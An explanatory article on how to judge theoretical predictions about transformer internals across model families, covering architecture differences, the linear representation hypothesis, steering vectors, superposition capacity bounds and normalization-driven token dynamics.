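# What makes a theoretical prediction about transformer internals credible across model families

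## Transformers, model families and what counts as a prediction

A transformer is a type of neural network that processes a sequence, usually text, by repeatedly passing information from earlier positions to later ones. Nearly all large language models are transformers, including OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma. Developers choose the architecture and the data, but training sets the billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers are for. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out by studying the network's internal computations as well as its outputs. Some of its results are theoretical. Researchers start from assumptions about how a transformer stores or moves information and derive predictions about its internals. Most tests of these predictions use a few models, often small ones. Whether a successful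 test is a reason to expect the same result in another developer's model depends on what the two models have in common and how researchers arrived at the prediction.

### One token's path through the model

Take the text "The capital of France is". A tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Follow the last one, "is". The model looks up a vector for it in an embedding table. In Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, that vector has 4,096 entries. It is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector to which every layer adds its output. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by a feed-forward block. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after any layer as a plain sum:

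stream = embedding + all attention outputs so far + all feed-forward outputs so far

Nothing overwrites anything. A block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its opposite.

A normalization layer rescales the stream's vector before it enters a block. Llama uses RMSNorm, which *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) gives as √d · h/‖h‖, where h is the vector, d is its number of entries and ‖h‖ is its length. The vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13), so the block receives the vector's direction but not its length. LayerNorm, the older variant, also subtracts the mean of the entries.

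Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies the normalized vector for "is" by a learned matrix to get a query. Two more learned matrices give every token up to and including "is" a key and a value. A token's score is the dot product of the query with that token's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head sums the values using these weights, and a last matrix maps the result back to the width of the stream. A head that puts most of its weight on "France" therefore copies something about France into the stream at "is".

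The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It expands the vector to a greater width, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. After the last layer, the model normalizes the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The dot product of each row with the vector is that token's score. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and ideally "Paris" has one of the highest.

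### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Barez and colleagues require that the internal structure predict the presence of the property, and that changing the structure change the related behaviour. The proposed structure is often a direction, a fixed vector along which the residual stream extends further the more strongly the property holds. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that features in general are represented this way, though researchers disagree over what "linear" means.

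In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but for far more that are almost perpendicular. Storing features along these almost perpendicular directions causes interference, meaning that reading one feature picks up a little of the others. Barez and colleagues regard superposition as a hypothesis about large language models, not an established fact. Its usual sign, a single neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts, can also arise without it.

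A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. The best-known circuit contains an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. For example, given the sequence A B C A B, the model should continue with C. A head in an earlier layer writes information about each token into the stream of the next position, so the position of C also holds information about B. At the second B, the induction head uses that information to find C and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found this pair of heads in 2021, in a two-layer model with no feed-forward blocks. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

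### What differs between families

A model family is a set of models that share a developer's architecture, tokenizer and training recipe, usually in several sizes. Examples include Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, which the non-profit EleutherAI released for research. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, remarks on how little the overall structure has changed since GPT-2 in 2019. Attention and feed-forward blocks still alternate around a residual stream, and the model still predicts the next token. Raschka's comparison of four representative designs shows that the differences are inside the blocks.

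| Design | Normalization | Position encoding | Attention | Feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | LayerNorm | Learned, absolute | Multi-head | GELU |
| Llama 3 | RMSNorm | Rotary | Grouped-query | SwiGLU |
| Qwen3 8B | RMSNorm | Rotary | Grouped-query with QK-Norm | SwiGLU |
| Gemma 3 27B | RMSNorm at extra points | Rotary | Grouped-query with QK-Norm, local and global layers | GeGLU |

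Position encoding supplies word order, which the scores described above would mostly ignore. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each absolute position to the embedding. Rotary encoding (RoPE) instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so the score reflects how far apart two tokens are. Grouped-query attention shares keys and values among several heads to save memory, and QK-Norm normalizes queries and keys before scoring. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens. GELU is a smooth nonlinear function, while SwiGLU and GeGLU multiply two projections of the input. Most models normalize before each block, but Gemma 3 normalizes before and after, and OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes only after.

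Family names are only a rough guide to these architectural details. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes Pythia-1b as combining the older LayerNorm with rotary encoding on only a quarter of each head's dimensions. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) compares a "GPT-2" architecture with a "LLaMA" one but gives both rotary encoding, which the original GPT-2 never had. Models also differ in their tokenizers, training data, optimizer settings and later fine-tuning, none of which appear in an architecture table.

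In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 models and recorded the largest activation anywhere in each. It was about 700,000 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B, but between roughly a hundred and a thousand in the Qwen3.5 models, one of which also has 27 billion parameters. Size alone does not explain the spread even within a family. In Gemma 2, the maximum was 2,992 at 2 billion parameters, 1,656 at 9 billion and 157,696 at 27 billion. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. A derivation that treats all entries of the residual stream as roughly equal in size therefore starts from a much worse approximation in some of these models than in others.

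The same mechanism can also appear at different depths in different models. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how a model reassembles a word that its tokenizer has split into pieces. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal value with the corresponding value from another input and measures the effect. In Llama 2 7B, attention in the second layer carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the feed-forward block combines the two. They found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. Models with rotary encoding completed most of the reassembly within 1 to 5 layers, while those with learned absolute positions took 5 to 10. A prediction based only on Llama could therefore have been right about the mechanism in the second group but wrong about its depth.

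### Description, explanation and prediction

The same study contains three kinds of claim. One kind describes what a single model does, such as the claim that one head in Llama 2 7B closes 17% of the gap between a failed and a successful reassembly. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position*, a paper that calls for a science of training, that most circuit analysis is description of this kind. It covers one model, often one saved copy of it, and when someone finds a circuit in GPT-2 Small, usually nobody knows whether GPT-2 Medium has it too.

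Busigin and Pinter also suggest why depth follows position encoding. A head with access to relative positions can identify the preceding token in one step, whereas a model with absolute positions must first work out which token comes just before. This explanation fits all twelve models, but they came up with it after seeing the results and say it is untested.

Their third claim is a prediction. If the early layers do the reassembling, then a single direction in the stream at that depth should already show whether it will succeed. In Llama 2 7B, one direction separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With shuffled labels, the score dropped to about 0.5. The prediction could have failed, but the risk was modest. Earlier work had already found word-level information in early and middle layers, so rival accounts would have implied something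 similar.

A good fit to known results is weak evidence for an explanation because several explanations can fit the same results. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites two teams that analysed the same model on the same algorithmic task and reached contradictory explanations that both looked valid. The paper therefore separates accuracy, the probability an explanation gives to the data it was built on, from fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data that arrive later. It also favours explanations that are hard to vary, because a small adjustment cannot rescue them from a bad result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that interpretability claims remain descriptive unless they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

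Biderman and colleagues use Darwin's moth as an example of the stronger kind of claim. In 1862 Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar with a nectar spur nearly 30 centimetres long, and inferred that a moth with a proboscis of similar length must exist. Naturalists found it about four decades later.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the prediction came first. John Maynard Keynes thought it does not, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). On this view, an advance prediction impresses people because whoever makes it usually has independent grounds for the hypothesis, and the support comes from those grounds. A more workable criterion is use-novelty, which counts evidence as novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the evidence was already known. Astronomers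 knew about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein, but he did not use it to construct general relativity. Interpretability needs this criterion because researchers have already measured the popular open models many times.

John Worrall's refinement is especially useful for theories with adjustable constants. Data that a theorist uses to set a constant support that version of the theory only if something else supports the theory's core. So if a theory of transformers has a constant fitted on GPT-2, its agreement with GPT-2 is weak evidence for the theory. The theorist can test it by applying the same constant, or a rule for changing it, to Qwen.

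Deborah Mayo emphasizes severe tests, which a false hypothesis would probably fail. Searching for a match makes a test less severe. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 attention heads, so a pattern that turns up by chance in one head out of a hundred will turn up in about ten of them. Someone who looks through all the heads and reports the best match has not tested the hypothesis severely.

### From assumption to measurement

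Any prediction about a model's internals involves the same steps. The theorist derives a quantity from a set of assumptions and usually has to choose a measurable proxy for it. Someone then measures the quantity or its proxy and compares the theory with rival explanations of the result.

In an invented example, an attention head picks out an earlier mention of a name. The theorist assumes that the mention's score exceeds every other token's by a fixed margin *m*, and that all the other scores are equal. With *n* other tokens, softmax then gives the mention a weight of e^*m* / (e^*m* + *n*). The derived quantity is the weight at each length of text, and the stand-in is the average weight on the mention over a thousand made-up passages. With 100 other tokens, the average is 0.60. This sets *m* at about 5 but doesn't yet support the theory, because some value of *m* would fit any weight. Once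 *m* is fixed, the theory has no free parameters left, so it predicts a weight of about 0.13 with 1,000 other tokens.

Suppose the measurement gives 0.14. A rival theory could still explain this result: perhaps the head attends more to nearby tokens, and longer passages put the mention further back. To distinguish the two explanations, the theorist keeps the mention 50 tokens back and adds text only before it. The weight should still fall if the margin theory is right, but stay the same if only distance matters.

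The assumptions do not always hold in other model families. Many models have an attention sink, which is a token, usually the first, that draws much of the attention regardless of its meaning. Where one exists, the other scores are not equal, and extra text reduces the weight on the mention less than the formula predicts. In Gemma 3's local layers, *n* cannot exceed 1,023, so the weight should stop falling once the passage fills the window. This counts as a further prediction, rather than a repair to the theory, only if the theorist states it before measuring Gemma.

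Real studies have problems at each of these links. On assumptions, *Position* (2026), a different paper from Biderman's with the same short title, asks anyone who makes a causal claim about a model's internals to list what the claim depends on, test at least one item, and say how the conclusion changes if it fails. Busigin and Pinter measured successful reassembly indirectly, by the similarity near the end of the network between the vector for a split word and the vector for the same word left whole. When they checked this measure against behaviour, split words in the most similar fifth led to the same top next-token prediction as the whole word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the least similar fifth. The measure is good but imperfect, as they acknowledge, because a model might represent the word adequately in some other form.

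A massive activation is an extreme value in a few channels of the residual stream for a few tokens. A common criterion requires it to exceed 100 and to be more than 1,000 times the token's median value. By that rule, 20 of the 24 models in the main survey by Chen and colleagues have massive activations. Qwen2.5-1.5B peaks at 7,968 but fails because its median is also high, so the ratio reaches only about 574. Whether it counts as an exception to a general law therefore depends on the chosen threshold. On rival explanations, Barez and colleagues complain that many studies omit simple baselines, such as random activations, and report mainly the examples that worked.

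No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. A derivation shows what must be true if its assumptions hold. Small trained models show whether training can produce the predicted structure, and random baselines show how much of a result would appear without that structure. Interventions on a single model test cause and effect in that model. Replication across seeds, sizes and families tests how widely a finding holds. Retraining with one design choice changed can show whether the finding depends on that choice, and tests on larger models show whether it still holds at that scale.

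## The assumption that features are directions

Many theoretical predictions about transformers start from the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues gave it its best-known wording in 2022. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 2 new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. A large share of these papers take the hypothesis for granted to justify a method.

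### Several claims under one name

Take the feature "this text is in French". Saying that a model represents it linearly can mean at least four things:

- A linear probe can read it. Some vector *w* exists whose dot product with the activation, plus a constant, gives the feature's value.
- Adding a vector changes behaviour. Push the stream along some vector *v*, and the model is more likely to continue in French.
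- Features add up. The activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's strength.
- Every feature the model uses works this way.

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. The strong version of the assumption, that all features are linear, is easy to refute because one counterexample is enough. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute because a defender can always reply that a feature found to be nonlinear was not one of them.

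Lee and colleagues therefore propose in their survey that researchers who claim linearity specify the model, the location inside it, the feature, and the distribution of texts used for the test, along with an error measure and a tolerance ε. The model represents the feature linearly at that location if, for some matrix *W* and constant *b*, the average error of *Wh* + *b* is at most ε, where *h* is the activation. The model uses this representation only if it meets a separate condition, that changing the representation changes the output in the way the feature implies.

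Whether a linear probe can find a feature can depend on how the feature is defined. Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time. Using the same network and board, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to tell the current player's pieces from the opponent's, and accuracy rose to 99%.

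The main theoretical derivations of linearity, including the one that Park and colleagues built on a "causal inner product", apply only to the last vector before the unembedding matrix. Experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, which those derivations don't cover. Whether a feature is linear may also depend on the training data. Merullo and colleagues found that GPT-J and OLMo 7B encode the relation between a country and its capital linearly but not the one between a company and its chief executive, and they trace the difference to how often the pairs occur together in the training data. If that is right, two families with the same architecture could differ in which features are linear.

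### When two representations count as the same

A claim that covers several models also needs a rule for deciding when two representations are equivalent. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that different versions of the hypothesis use different rules, usually without stating them.

Researchers often compare a steering vector (one they add to the activations to change behaviour) with a probe by measuring the angle between them, but that angle depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose both vectors are (1, 1), and someone then describes the same activations in new coordinates, with the first coordinate doubled. The steering vector is a displacement, so it becomes (2, 1). The probe has to become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings, so the two vectors now point in different directions.

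The architecture does not fix the coordinate system inside an attention head. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every attention score unchanged, but it can change the angle between two keys. Rotary encoding restricts the choice of matrix but still leaves some freedom.

The coordinates of Llama's residual stream have no natural match to the coordinates of Qwen's, and the two streams may differ in width. Some claims, such as "a linear probe can read this feature" or "this feature occupies two dimensions", remain true under any invertible linear change of coordinates, so they can be compared across families directly. Claims about angles and lengths require a reason for preferring one way of measuring them. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model, but they want evidence that it is stable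 across training seeds before anyone attributes it to something more general.

### Storing a feature and reading it

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that storing features as a sum and reading them out with a dot product are different properties. They call the first linear representation and the second linear accessibility.

A model with two dimensions might store "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then produces the sum, (1.6, 0.8). Reading "cat" along its own direction gives 1.6 instead of 1, because "happy" contributes 0.6. The probe (1, −0.75) corrects for this and gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1. For "happy", the probe (0, 1.25) also gives 1. Linear readout is perfect even though the storage vectors are far from perpendicular, because each probe is perpendicular to the *other* feature's storage vector.

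Now store a third feature, "question", along (0.6, −0.8). A perfect probe (*p*, *q*) for "cat" must satisfy three equations:

- *p* = 1, to respond to "cat"
- 0.6*p* + 0.8*q* = 0, to ignore "happy"
- 0.6*p* − 0.8*q* = 0, to ignore "question"

Adding the last two equations gives *p* = 0, which contradicts the first, so no perfect linear probe exists. But if no text has more than one of the three features, no information is lost, because the vector always lies on one of three distinct lines and a nonlinear rule can identify which one. The best linear probe for "cat", (0.625, 0), outputs 0.625 when "cat" is fully present and 0.375 when one of the others is. A cutoff at 0.5 would still get every yes-or-no answer right, but the probe would be a poor measure of strength.

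The condition that few features occur together is essential because without it, no decoder could distinguish some combinations of features. For example, "happy" and "question" at half strength each add up to (0.6, 0), the same vector that "cat" produces at strength 0.6.

The distinction matters inside a transformer because a feed-forward neuron takes a dot product before it applies its nonlinear function, so it can use a linearly readable feature in one step. A feature that is only linearly stored may take more computation to extract.

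### How many features fit

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions *d* a layer needs in order to store *m* features and read each one with a linear probe. They assume that the activation is exactly a weighted sum of feature vectors, that at most *k* features are active at once, and that strengths lie between −1 and 1. Every probe must be accurate to within ε for every allowed combination of features. For a fixed ε, they prove that

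*d* on the order of *k*² log *m* is enough,

and that, unless ε is very small,

*d* on the order of (*k*² / log *k*) · log(*m*/*k*) is necessary.

The first result comes from choosing the feature vectors at random. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and with enough dimensions no two of them have a dot product above ε/*k*. At most *k* features are active at once, and each adds an error of less than ε/*k* to a reading, so the total error stays below ε.

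The lower bound is harder to prove because storage vectors and probes may differ. Garg and colleagues put all the dot products between probes and storage vectors in one table, which has rank at most *d* because the vectors have only *d* dimensions. A large table with values near one on the diagonal and tiny values everywhere else must have a high rank, so if *d* is too small, some off-diagonal entries must be large. They then use a counting argument to show that at least 2*k* other features interfere with a single probe. At least *k* of these shift its reading in the same direction, and their combined effect exceeds the error limit.

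The construction in the proof needs about 4*k*² ln(*m*)/ε² dimensions. For a million features, with four active at once and an error below 0.5, that is about 3,500, which fits in Llama 2 7B's 4,096. A billion features would need only about 5,300. The requirement grows faster with the number of active features, roughly as the square of *k*, so doubling *k* from four to eight raises it to about 14,000 for a million features. A nonlinear decoder needs only on the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, according to classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements.

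These results show that such an arrangement is possible, but they do not show that training finds it, and nobody knows how many features are active in a typical text. The guarantee also covers every sparse combination of features, including ones that no real text would produce, so a model could need fewer dimensions if occasional errors were acceptable. The theorem does establish that limited width does not rule out superposition, provided that few features are active at once.

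Linear readout doesn't require unrelated features to have nearly perpendicular directions, although they are often predicted to. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which readout works even though all the storage vectors point in almost the same direction. They add one large shared vector to every storage vector and a second to every probe. The prediction of near-perpendicularity holds only if storage vectors and probes all have lengths close to one. Finding non-perpendicular features in Gemma therefore would not refute linear storage or linear readout there.

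### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give the best-known counterexample to one-direction features in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped similar dictionary vectors and looked for groups whose activity filled a plane without splitting into independent parts. In GPT-2, they found days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, each arranged in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

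Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8, so it could not use the circle for this task. In Mistral and Llama, they moved the activation at the weekday's token to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

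How much this counts against linearity depends on which claim is being tested. If the seven days of the week are equally spaced around a circle of radius one, a probe along Monday's direction gives 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less for the rest, so a linear probe with a cutoff of 0.8 identifies Monday perfectly. But no single steering vector can shift every day two days later, because the step from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Saturday. No single direction captures the cyclic order of the days, either.

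Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B calculates dates by ordinary addition rather than by rotating around a calendar circle. To find the month six months after August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition takes place in layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, where they found no calendar circle; one appears there only in layers 22 to 25. When they copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. It never answered with a month. The circle at the word "August" may well supply the input, as the experiments of Engels and colleagues suggest, but the model doesn't use it to do the addition. The features that carry the sum are also circular, with periods such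 as 2, 5 and 10, so Llama still uses features with more than one dimension, though not the ones that the shape of the calendar suggested.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between two days on the weekday circle carry meaning. Engels and colleagues had seen "very late on Monday" shift towards Tuesday in Mistral, as if the circle represented time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" had effects of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's guess at the hour of an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

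Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved inward along one day's spoke rather than around the ring. This roughly fits the linear picture, in which each day has its own direction and the length reflects confidence. Additivity also held up fairly well. They took excerpts from web text that ended in a weekday and swapped in the other six days. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven activations together, and subtracting this shared shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the ring's radius. Weekdays are discrete, though, so colours or temperatures might behave differently.

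### Magnitude in place of direction

A circular feature lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found an encoding with no such plane. They trained gated recurrent units to memorize up to nine symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and repeat them in order. These older networks read a sequence one step at a time and keep a single vector as memory.

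The smallest networks gave each symbol the same direction wherever it occurred and marked its position by magnitude. Decimal notation similarly stores the digits of 3.72 at different scales, and no linear function of the number returns the 7. A reader has to identify the 3 and subtract it first. The networks subtracted each symbol by feeding it back in as the next input, which removed the symbol with the largest magnitude and exposed the next. Csordás and colleagues call these onion representations.

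To test the idea, they changed one stored symbol and checked whether the network then repeated the altered sequence. The first method assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, the second assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols, and the third assumed the onion code.

| Size of memory vector | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, single symbols | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
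| Linear, pairs | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

All the networks could do the task, the smallest with 95% accuracy. In the two smallest, only the onion method worked. This refutes the strong version of the hypothesis for neural networks in general. Its relevance to transformers is less certain, because Csordás and colleagues did not test any and the onion code suits only tasks that recall items in a fixed order. Larger networks, which had room for linear codes, also used those instead.

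The small networks switched to an onion code because a linear code needs a separate direction for each symbol in each position. That comes to nearly 300 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions, while the onion code needs only 30. Language models also have far more features than dimensions, so they may be under similar pressure, and the result may not be a quirk of small networks. Normalization layers would not rule out an onion code, since they rescale the large and small parts of a sum together.

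### When steering vectors fail

Steering tests the claim that adding a vector changes behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, such as preferring ten dollars now to a hundred dollars next week. For each behaviour, Braun took 250 questions, recorded the layer 13 activation after an answer that showed the behaviour and after one that did not, and averaged the differences to get the steering vector. Braun then added this vector to the stream on 500 new questions.

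If a behaviour had a single direction, the 250 differences would all point roughly the same way. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, they largely did. For the hardest, many differences were close to perpendicular to their average. When the differences agreed more closely, steering tended to have larger effects and to have the opposite of the intended effect on fewer questions. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector.

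*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of this work, compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven had a positive effect on average and none was clearly the best, but the resulting vectors often pointed in different directions. If a behaviour had one true direction, its vectors should have agreed more, unless each prompt style also added something of its own to the vector.

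Braun concludes that a single straight line is too simple an approximation for many behaviours. The correlations fit this explanation but do not establish it. Braun tested one model, at one layer, on multiple-choice questions, where the model's preference for certain answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", can interfere. Braun also cites a study by Tan and colleagues that used the same datasets on Llama 2-7B-Chat and Qwen-14B-Chat. Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. This could mean the two families represent the behaviours similarly, or that some of the datasets are incoherent.

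Steering can also fail for a feature the model has. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) introduces a score for how linearly accessible a concept is in the model's output space. Across 24 concept families, the score had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-7B. Some concepts were present in the residual stream but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect. A failed steering attempt is therefore evidence only against the vector and location tested, and a probe might still read the feature there.

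### What survives if linearity is approximate

Defenders of the hypothesis can reasonably answer that a circle of weekdays is still linear, in the sense that it lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Engels and colleagues agree, and reject only the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has argued that one-dimensionality was never the more important part of the hypothesis. This answer works only if the subspace is small and the model can set the value within it independently of other features. Without those conditions the hypothesis would rule out nothing, because any set of activations lies in some linear subspace, even if it is the whole space. The onion code doesn't meet the independence condition, because all positions share the same directions.

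The other defence is that linearity holds well enough over the range that matters. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the approximate linearity of many high-level properties a central finding of recent research, but also notes evidence that refusal and truthfulness take up several dimensions. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists successful cases in several model families, such as the sentiment of film reviews in GPT-2 and Pythia.

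Whether a prediction can rely on an approximation depends on how the approximation's errors affect it. Write the activation as a sum of feature vectors plus a remainder *r* that those vectors don't capture. The remainder shifts the reading of a probe *w* by at most the length of *w* times the length of *r*. In the happy cat example, the probe for "cat" has length 1.25, so a remainder of length 0.2 shifts the reading by at most 0.25, and a yes-or-no answer with a cutoff at 0.5 is still right. If "happy" instead lay along (0.96, 0.28), almost parallel to "cat", the probe would need a length of about 3.6. The same remainder could shift the reading by 0.7 and reverse the answer.

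Predictions about classification therefore still hold under a modest departure from linearity, as long as the features are not nearly parallel. Predictions about the average direction of a small steering effect, and about which of two behaviours will be easier to steer, also hold. The capacity result holds in a weaker form. The error limit grows by the length of the probe times the length of the remainder, but the number of features can still far exceed the number of dimensions.

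Predictions about individual inputs are less safe, since a steering vector that works on average can have the opposite effect on a particular question. Extrapolation is also risky, because strong steering degrades a model's text and a straight line that fits small changes may not fit large ones. Predictions of exact angles between features are the least safe, because even perfectly linear storage and readout do not determine those angles.

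Removing a feature is also harder than reading it. If researchers delete one axis of the weekday circle, the other axis can still distinguish all seven days. With Monday on the deleted axis, for example, the days have seven different positions along the remaining one, from about −0.97 to 0.97. Showing that a model lacks a feature is harder still. If a linear probe finds a feature in Llama but not in Qwen, Qwen may lack the feature, or it may store the same information in a form that the probe cannot read.

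## The assumptions of fixed norms and idealized softmax

Many derivations about transformers both assume that every token's vector has the same length and replace softmax with a function that is easier to analyse. These simplifications are connected because an attention score is a dot product, so the lengths of the vectors limit how far one score can exceed another. That difference determines how sharply softmax can focus on one token.

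### What normalization fixes

RMSNorm rescales every vector that a block reads to length √*d*, which is 64 in Llama 2 7B. The model then multiplies each entry by a learned number, so the final length varies somewhat with the vector's direction. The residual stream has no fixed length and usually grows from layer to layer.

This growth limits how much late layers can change the stream's direction, which is all that later blocks receive. Suppose a block adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to the stream. If the stream's length is also 10, its direction turns by 45 degrees. If the stream has grown to 100, the same output turns it by less than 6 degrees.

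Normalization also bounds attention scores. Queries and keys are linear functions of the normalized vector, so for a given set of weights, every score lies between −*B* and *B* for some *B* that doesn't depend on the length of the text. The assumption of fixed norms is therefore roughly right for the input to each block but wrong for the residual stream.

### Tokens as particles on a sphere

In *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) model tokens as particles on the unit sphere, with depth as time. Each token *x* moves along the sphere towards a weighted average of all the tokens, where the weight on token *y* is proportional to e^(β *x*·*y*). The constant β sets how strongly the weight is concentrated on tokens similar to *x*.

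The model has one attention head and no feed-forward blocks. Its query, key and value matrices all equal the identity matrix at every layer, so attention always pulls tokens towards each other. In three or more dimensions, all tokens converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. In simulations, the tokens first formed a few clusters, which merged only slowly. Geshkovski and colleagues think this long intermediate stage is the relevant one for real models, since a single point would leave no variety in the output.

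The theory was tested on one trained model, ALBERT XLarge v2, with one paragraph from Wikipedia. Similarity between tokens rose over the model's 24 layers, and rose further when the model was run for 48. The learned scaling in ALBERT's normalization was nearly uniform, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008, which supports modeling tokens as points on a sphere. But ALBERT was one of the models on which the theory was least likely to fail, because it reuses the same weights at every layer, as the theory assumes. GPT and Llama models use different weights at each layer.

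The sphere also describes an older design, Post-LN, in which normalization acts on the residual stream itself after each addition, as Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*. GPT and Llama use Pre-LN, which normalizes only the copy that a block reads. Under Pre-LN, a token's direction changes at the Post-LN speed divided by the length *r* of its vector.

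To see what this does, take tokens that all have the same cosine similarity to each other, and let ε be the amount by which it falls short of 1. When the tokens are nearly aligned, ε changes at these rates:

- Post-LN: −2ε, so ε shrinks like e^(−2*t*)
- Pre-LN: −2ε/*r*

Aligned tokens keep increasing each other's length, so *r* grows in proportion to *t*, and under Pre-LN ε shrinks only in proportion to 1/*t*². If each layer counts as one unit of time, between layers 8 and 32 ε shrinks by a factor of nearly 10²¹ under Post-LN and 16 under Pre-LN.

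The second figure is also idealized because it assumes that lengths grow like *t*. Karagodin and colleagues acknowledge that they grow like √*t* in networks with random weights. Putting *r* = √*t* into the same equation gives a factor of about 80,000. Fixing the norm therefore makes little difference to where the tokens end up in this model, but it determines whether a 32-layer network gets anywhere near that state.

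The analysis also predicts a difference between model families. Normalizing both before and after each block, as Gemma 3 does, should move tokens much further in the earliest layers than Pre-LN does, but tokens should cluster just as slowly in later layers. Karagodin and colleagues did not test this on a trained model, and they too left out feed-forward blocks.

The sphere model also lets every token attend to every other, a simplification that affects where the tokens end up. GPT and Llama use causal attention, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) gives conditions under which causal attention with RMSNorm moves tokens to two opposite points. Simulations with grouped-query attention, the variant used in Llama 3, showed the same pattern.

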